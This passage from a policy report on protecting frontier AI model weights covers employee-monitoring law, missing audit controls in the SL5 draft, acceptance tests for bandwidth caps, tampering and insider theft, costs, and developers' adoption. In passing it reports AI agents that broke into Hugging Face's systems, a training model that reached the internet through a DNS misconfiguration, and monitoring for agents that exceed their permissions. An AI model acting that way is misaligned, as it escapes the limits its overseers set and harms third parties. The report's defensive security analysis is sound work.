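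California's privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. Employers must tell staff what they collect, why, and how long they will keep it, and staff can ask to see their data. The collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A separate California law requires notice and consent when an outside agency carries out background investigations, but it affects the repeat screening more than the logs.

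In Illinois, a private employer generally has to explain the purpose in writing and obtain a written release before taking someone's fingerprint or face scan. It has to destroy the data once the purpose has ended, and no later than three years after its last dealings with the person. Employees can sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A data centre there could avoid much of this by using a card and a code at the door, but staff can share those more easily than a fingerprint.

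In the European Union, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring employees and has to keep the monitoring proportionate. Consent is usually a weak basis, because employees can't easily refuse. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, has a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. In 2017, Germany's highest labour court ruled against an employer that had secretly recorded an employee's keystrokes without a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct. A developer with a German office should expect to negotiate with the works council before it logs every command.

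Much of this becomes easier if the developer monitors protected rooms and workstations closely and leaves the rest of employees' lives alone. A terminal without email or web browsing holds little private information. The developer should also tell employees in advance what it records, which may deter some of them from cooperating with a thief.

Duties to delete personal data seem to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. The developer can resolve this by encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and chaining the encrypted versions. To delete a person's entries, the developer destroys their key, which makes the entries unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Destroying a key should require two people, because an intruder would also want to make entries unreadable.

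### The missing audit controls in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft has no section on logging and mentions it only in passing. It covers ten of NIST's families of security controls, but not the audit family. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to check the attestation of AI chips continuously and keep a tamper-evident log of the results. They also ask for a count of the bandwidth used and a record of what escorted visitors do in protected rooms. The draft does not specify which accesses to weights to record, how long to keep the entries or who may delete them.

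The omission is probably a matter of timing, because this first version covers only preparations that take a long time, and the government baselines behind the full standard already contain audit controls. Developers don't have to wait for the full standard. NIST's catalogue includes controls for write-once storage, keeping logs on a physically separate system, protecting them with cryptography and requiring two people to approve deletion.

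General audit controls aren't written for an enclave behind a bandwidth cap. The log room, its one-way links and the terminals where analysts search the record are construction decisions with long lead times, so they belong in the part of the standard that the task force has already drafted.

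## Testing the measures, their cost and who has adopted them

A developer has to find out whether the three measures work before using them to protect a critical model. The usual method is an acceptance test, in which the buyer tries a new system under agreed conditions and rejects it if it fails. The best time to run the test is while the enclave is still empty, so testers can attack it without putting real weights at risk.

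### Four tests and what counts as failure

The thresholds in this table are suggestions, which a developer should adjust to its own cap and guards.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy weights | Take full control of the enclave's servers and try to send out a 1 TB file | More data gets out than the cap allows, or any gets out by another route |
| Altered workstation | Change the firmware on some machines and hide devices in others | A server accepts altered firmware, or inspectors miss a device |
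| Deleted log entry | Create a suspicious event, then erase it with an administrator's account | No alarm within ten minutes, or no intact copy |
| Cooperating insider | Work with an employee who has agreed to help steal decoy weights | The decoy gets out, or the alarm comes too late to have stopped a real theft |

The dummy file should consist of random numbers, which nobody can compress, so the number of bytes that arrive outside accurately measures the leak. If the testers generate the numbers from a secret seed, they can also recognise a fragment wherever it turns up. They don't have to wait five years for a result, because a cap of 7 kbit/s lets out at most 75.6 MB a day. If a receiver outside has collected 100 MB after 24 hours, the cap is faulty.

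The testers should send data from every server at once, and try to get data out through the management network, the backup links and the confirmations sent during downloads. They should also cut power to the limiter to check that it then blocks the link. Under the SL5 draft, the cap should hold even if nobody notices the theft, so the security team should ignore alarms during one run and respond to them in another.

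Firmware changes are quick to test. A tester installs an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, connects the workstation and sees whether the server refuses it. To test whether inspectors can detect hardware tampering, specialists fit a harmless device between the keyboard and the main circuit board of a machine in its normal place, in the time a guard would take to arrive. Inspectors then check every machine without knowing which ones the specialists visited. If they find all ten of ten planted devices, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Finding all 30 of 30 lowers that limit to about 10 per cent.

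Thiergart and colleagues want developers to run a similar check on a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The check would confirm that the host computer can't read the chip's memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

The log test needs two attempts to delete an entry, one from an administrator's account on a weight server and one from an account on the log store, because different people control the two systems. If a log administrator can delete an entry alone, the log store has failed, even if an alarm sounds. The testers should also do something that ought to appear in the log, such as plugging in a drive, without trying to delete the entry. If the entry is missing, the server never recorded the event.

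The insider exercise combines the other tests. An engineer with normal access agrees in writing to take part, and only a few people, such as the chief executive and a lawyer, know about it. The engineer uses a plausible pretext to ask a colleague to approve the release of a decoy key, submits a program with a hidden function for signing, and tries to carry a drive out of the building. If the colleague approves the false request, the developer should change the procedure and not punish the colleague, or staff will learn to hide their mistakes. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included red-team exercises that simulate insiders, as well as fake model weights as bait for intruders.

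How quickly an alarm must be raised depends on the bandwidth cap. At 1 Mbit/s, where the compressed example model takes 13 days to copy, an alarm on day 12 leaves little time to confirm the theft and cut the link. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes much faster targets for monitoring AI agents, with an alert due within 30 minutes of the company's system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In one hour, a 1 Mbit/s link can transfer 450 MB, about 0.3 per cent of the compressed model, while a 10 Gbit/s link can transfer 4.5 TB, more than four uncompressed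 copies.

### What a passed test proves

A failed test proves that a weakness exists, but a passed test shows only that the testers didn't find one with the methods they tried. Finding all thirty planted devices is good evidence that inspectors can detect those kinds of device, but no evidence that they can detect a kind of implant no inspector has ever seen. A state in the OC5 class may well have such an implant.

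Commercial testers also work on a smaller scale than states. A team of ten that spends a few months on an exercise resembles an OC3 operation. A large developer could fund a team with the staff and budget of an OC4 operation, but it could not buy a state's intercepted communications, legal cover or sources inside suppliers.

Isolation can also fail through an untested detail. In August 2026 OpenAI described new network controls designed to keep an intruder who compromised one workload or service from reaching the internet. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access anyway, through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

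Testers who don't know a state's techniques can partly compensate by starting with the access those techniques would provide. For example, the developer can give them administrator rights on a weight server so they can test what a state could do after taking it over. The dummy-weights test starts this way, so passing it is better evidence than passing any of the other three tests. It doesn't show whether someone altered the bandwidth limiter before delivery or hid a radio transmitter in a server.

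Only intelligence agencies could test these measures with a state's own methods. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that the American government organise exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure. Thiergart made a similar suggestion in her 2025 talk. However, an agency has reason to hold back techniques, because the company would learn any it used, and it may prefer not to disclose a flaw that it could exploit elsewhere. The agency would also learn the layout of the enclave. A developer should therefore get a written agreement that the agency will report every flaw it finds, and should expect the agency not to use its best tools.

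AI models may narrow the gap between security tests and a real state operation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to get from the training environment to the live internet, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. A developer can run such tests every day, which no agency would do for it. But models can't recruit a technician or alter a chip at the factory, so they test only the software side of a state operation.

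### What the measures cost

Developers have published few figures on the cost of isolation. OpenAI says its stricter research environments brought "great cost and delays" but gives no amount. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines for isolated networks by the end of September 2026. In October it wrote that most of the work had gone into prototypes for measuring lost productivity, but it did not say how much productivity was lost. Anyone drawing up a budget must therefore estimate each item separately, and the dollar amounts below rest on assumed prices.

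Construction costs depend mainly on how many rooms have to meet the Red Zone rules. Thiergart and colleagues allow for some savings, because the building rules that apply depend on which threats the developer prioritises. A company worried only about the theft of weights and keys can leave out some of the rules it would need against sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

Staffing is easier to estimate. Under the draft's two-person rule, a room in use around the clock needs 336 custodian hours a week, or nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, the custodians alone would cost $2.7 million a year per room.

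Finding those people may be harder than paying them. Everyone in the draft's vetting scheme fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. From the third of the five levels, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they must give notice of travel, and custodians accept limits on where they can work after they leave. Many AI researchers could get a well-paid job elsewhere without these conditions. Thiergart pointed out that a large share of the technical staff at American developers are not citizens, that the companies could not replace them, and that government clearance is too slow for the industry. She also doubted that engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

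Slower research is probably the largest drawback, and its size is the least certain. Volkov and colleagues' guesses range from a 20 per cent loss of productivity, which would stretch a one-year project to 15 months, to a loss that would stretch it to ten years, which no company would accept. OpenAI reports that its monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, so a developer with $1 billion of such inference would pay another $200 million. This monitoring is meant to detect AI agents that exceed their permissions, so a developer would also need the engineers' logs and the bandwidth cap.

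Introducing new security requirements can itself delay research. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused many research workloads and checked each one before letting it resume. A month later, a significant number were still paused. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements.

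Repairs also take longer behind an air gap, because the supplier's engineer can't log in remotely and has to travel to the site and wait for an escort. If a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $2 per chip per hour, six extra idle hours cost $1.2 million. Keeping spare parts on site and a few vetted technicians on every shift would probably pay for itself after a handful of such failures.

### Six months' notice after years of preparation

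The SL5 Task Force does not expect developers to bear all these costs now. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it running within six months of the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months. Until a developer chooses SL5, its researchers can keep working much as they do today.

Six months is enough only if the slow work is already done. Security features have to be in a chip's design before the maker sends it to the factory, so buyers must ask for them while engineers are still choosing the architecture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers cannot gain influence over the design later. Shielding and soundproofing also need early planning because they belong inside a building's walls. The division in the next table is inferred from the draft's requirements.

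| | Ready before the decision | Possible within six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, interlocking doors, protected cable routes | Certifying the rooms and moving equipment in |
| Chips | Root of trust, memory isolation, encrypted links between chips | Testing a sample and loading the signing keys |
| Staff | Enough vetted custodians | Assigning shifts and practising emergencies |
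| Network | Encryption devices, one-way links and limiters, installed but idle | Disconnecting the internet and lowering the cap |
| Research tools | Versions that work offline and accept only signed code | Moving projects across one by one |

A developer that wants SL5 running at the end of 2028 has to decide by the middle of that year, when the chips must already be on site. If a new chip takes three years from architecture to delivery, the buyer had to agree on its requirements by mid-2025, before the task force had published its draft. The earliest SL5 sites will therefore probably have chips that lack some of the features and will need other controls to compensate, such as software that the developer has verified as a whole.

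Anthropic (2026) wrote in its security roadmap in May 2026 that initial discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It continued work on isolation anyway, and by October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

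### What developers have adopted

By late 2026, no developer's documents described all three of Microsoft's measures being used to protect a critical model. The table compares three companies' own accounts.

| Developer | Reports as in place | Has promised | Outside checks it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Locked-down devices for production work; longer retention of security logs | The highest safeguards for critical models, "likely" including the three measures | Outside red teams for high-risk models, where appropriate |
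| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections, including limits on outgoing data; a prototype of isolated work | Isolated inference soon; most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | Outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Frontier training without live internet; stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra | A rewritten safety framework | Alignment with auditable security standards |

OpenAI's record is the most informative because the company has had to secure a model that it rates critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified those safeguards, so OpenAI had to settle many of the details when it had such a model to secure.

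On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical rating for Astra's cyber capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the stricter controls that followed, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by then.

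These steps were mainly aimed at dangers other than theft. OpenAI's September statement named two that its safeguards had to cover: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The statement came closest to Microsoft's proposal when it mentioned weight protections, but it didn't say what they were. Some of the work still helps against theft, since a training cluster with no route to the internet contains the model and also removes a thief's easiest way to get the weights out. But OpenAI planned to offer Astra to customers, which rules out a low bandwidth cap on the servers that answer them.

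Outsiders have little evidence for judging OpenAI's security. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's security controls align with standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Auditors who apply these standards check whether a company's controls exist and operate as described, but they don't test whether a state could defeat them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, asked for outside audits with public results, or at least plain statements of which attacks a competent red team had tried and failed to carry out. OpenAI could make such statements without revealing much to an attacker.

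Anthropic has been more specific about its plans. Its October roadmap mentions a system that signs all internal traffic of model outputs and has so far caught one rare, harmless error. The company has begun to introduce controls from its inventory for isolated networks, but says it prioritised other work over the matching physical security. It has since added goals for data-centre security because it is building more of its own sites. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of insiders and intruders. This is close to the enhanced logging that Microsoft proposes.

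Anthropic thinks its AI systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. Its main target date for hardening its systems is 1 July 2027. If the early 2027 forecast is right, the models may be worth a top-priority state operation to steal them several months before the protections are complete.

None of these targets binds Anthropic. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that they are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to carry it out. Its current scaling policy, version 3.4, has a section on external review of its risk reports. Reviewers can judge the reasoning in a report, but they can only find out whether the controls hold if someone attacks the systems. The public roadmap is also redacted, and only full-time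 employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company receive the full version.

Microsoft has published the least about this tier. Its framework sets requirements for high-risk models but doesn't report which are in place, or for which model. The locked-down devices and longer log retention come from a general security programme that would help protect a critical model, although Microsoft didn't design it for that purpose.

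In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security around RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It presented this as advice for the whole industry, not as a description of security it had installed, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same.

### Can a company afford to isolate itself?

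Google DeepMind's condition reflects the most serious objection to isolation, that a company that slows down for security may lose to one that doesn't. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that falls three months behind has a little over half as much as its rival. Thiergart, who wants SL5, conceded in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies.

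OpenAI's experience shows that this pressure has limits. The company stopped important training runs despite fierce competition, and it has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Those delays lasted weeks or months and followed a public embarrassment, so they don't show that a company would accept permanently slower research. The task force's plan to prepare early and switch late answers the objection better. A developer pays for rooms and chips in advance, which hardly slows research, and accepts slower work only once its model is valuable enough for a state to put its best effort into stealing it. Automated research might reduce the slowdown further, since AI agents can work with local copies of software and documentation, and OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet.

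A less demanding option is to adopt whatever measures are tolerable now. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it moved staff from the isolated-network prototype to a long list of ordinary improvements that it judged would bring more safety. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, so getting many small things right matters more than one very ambitious project. Thiergart also thinks that developers can make attacks much more expensive even if they never reach SL5.

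A capable thief can go around partial measures. If a bandwidth cap misses one backup link, the thief can take the weights out through that link, and managers may be less careful because they have a cap. Hardware login keys, two-party approval and logs on a separate system each make some thefts harder even if the developer does nothing else, but an air gap or a bandwidth cap gives little protection until it is almost complete. A company with a limited budget should therefore start with login keys, approvals and logs, and treat an incomplete cap as practice for a complete one.

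Thiergart argues that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. She suggests that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given security level. The Institute for Security and Technology wants research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced technology for the American military. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where developers and security agencies could exchange information about threats. They doubt that market incentives alone will pay for protection against tampering. Protection against theft has a similar problem, because a developer bears the whole cost of its security while much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people.

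Government help has drawbacks too. Requiring security clearances could exclude many of the researchers a laboratory depends on, and an agency that helps to guard a model may come to expect access to it. States have also failed to protect their own secrets. These are good reasons to limit the help to things companies can't do themselves, such as warning of a specific operation, checking a candidate custodian against intelligence files and testing an enclave with the methods a state would use. A company that accepts such help can still run its own laboratory, and it can trace its cables and vet its staff before any agreement is in place.

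The remaining objection is that strong security could make the AI race more dangerous. A developer that feels safe from theft may be more willing to build a dangerous model. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to judge the developer's lead, so they may assume it is large and hurry. A state that can no longer steal a model could try to sabotage it instead, and Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply as AI begins to automate its own development.

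The best reply is that a developer with weak security gains little by slowing down, because a rival that can copy the weights at any time can catch up while the developer pauses for safety tests. A developer with a secure lead could use it to proceed more cautiously, although a bandwidth cap doesn't force it to. Both sides are guessing about how rival governments would react.

Outside inspection could reduce the danger from secrecy. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal in December 2026 on how governments could support this. In an isolated laboratory, these evaluators would need to be vetted and given terminals in the protected rooms, as well as their own share of the bandwidth budget for sending out their findings. A developer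 that wants outsiders to trust what happens in such a laboratory should plan for the evaluators when designing it.
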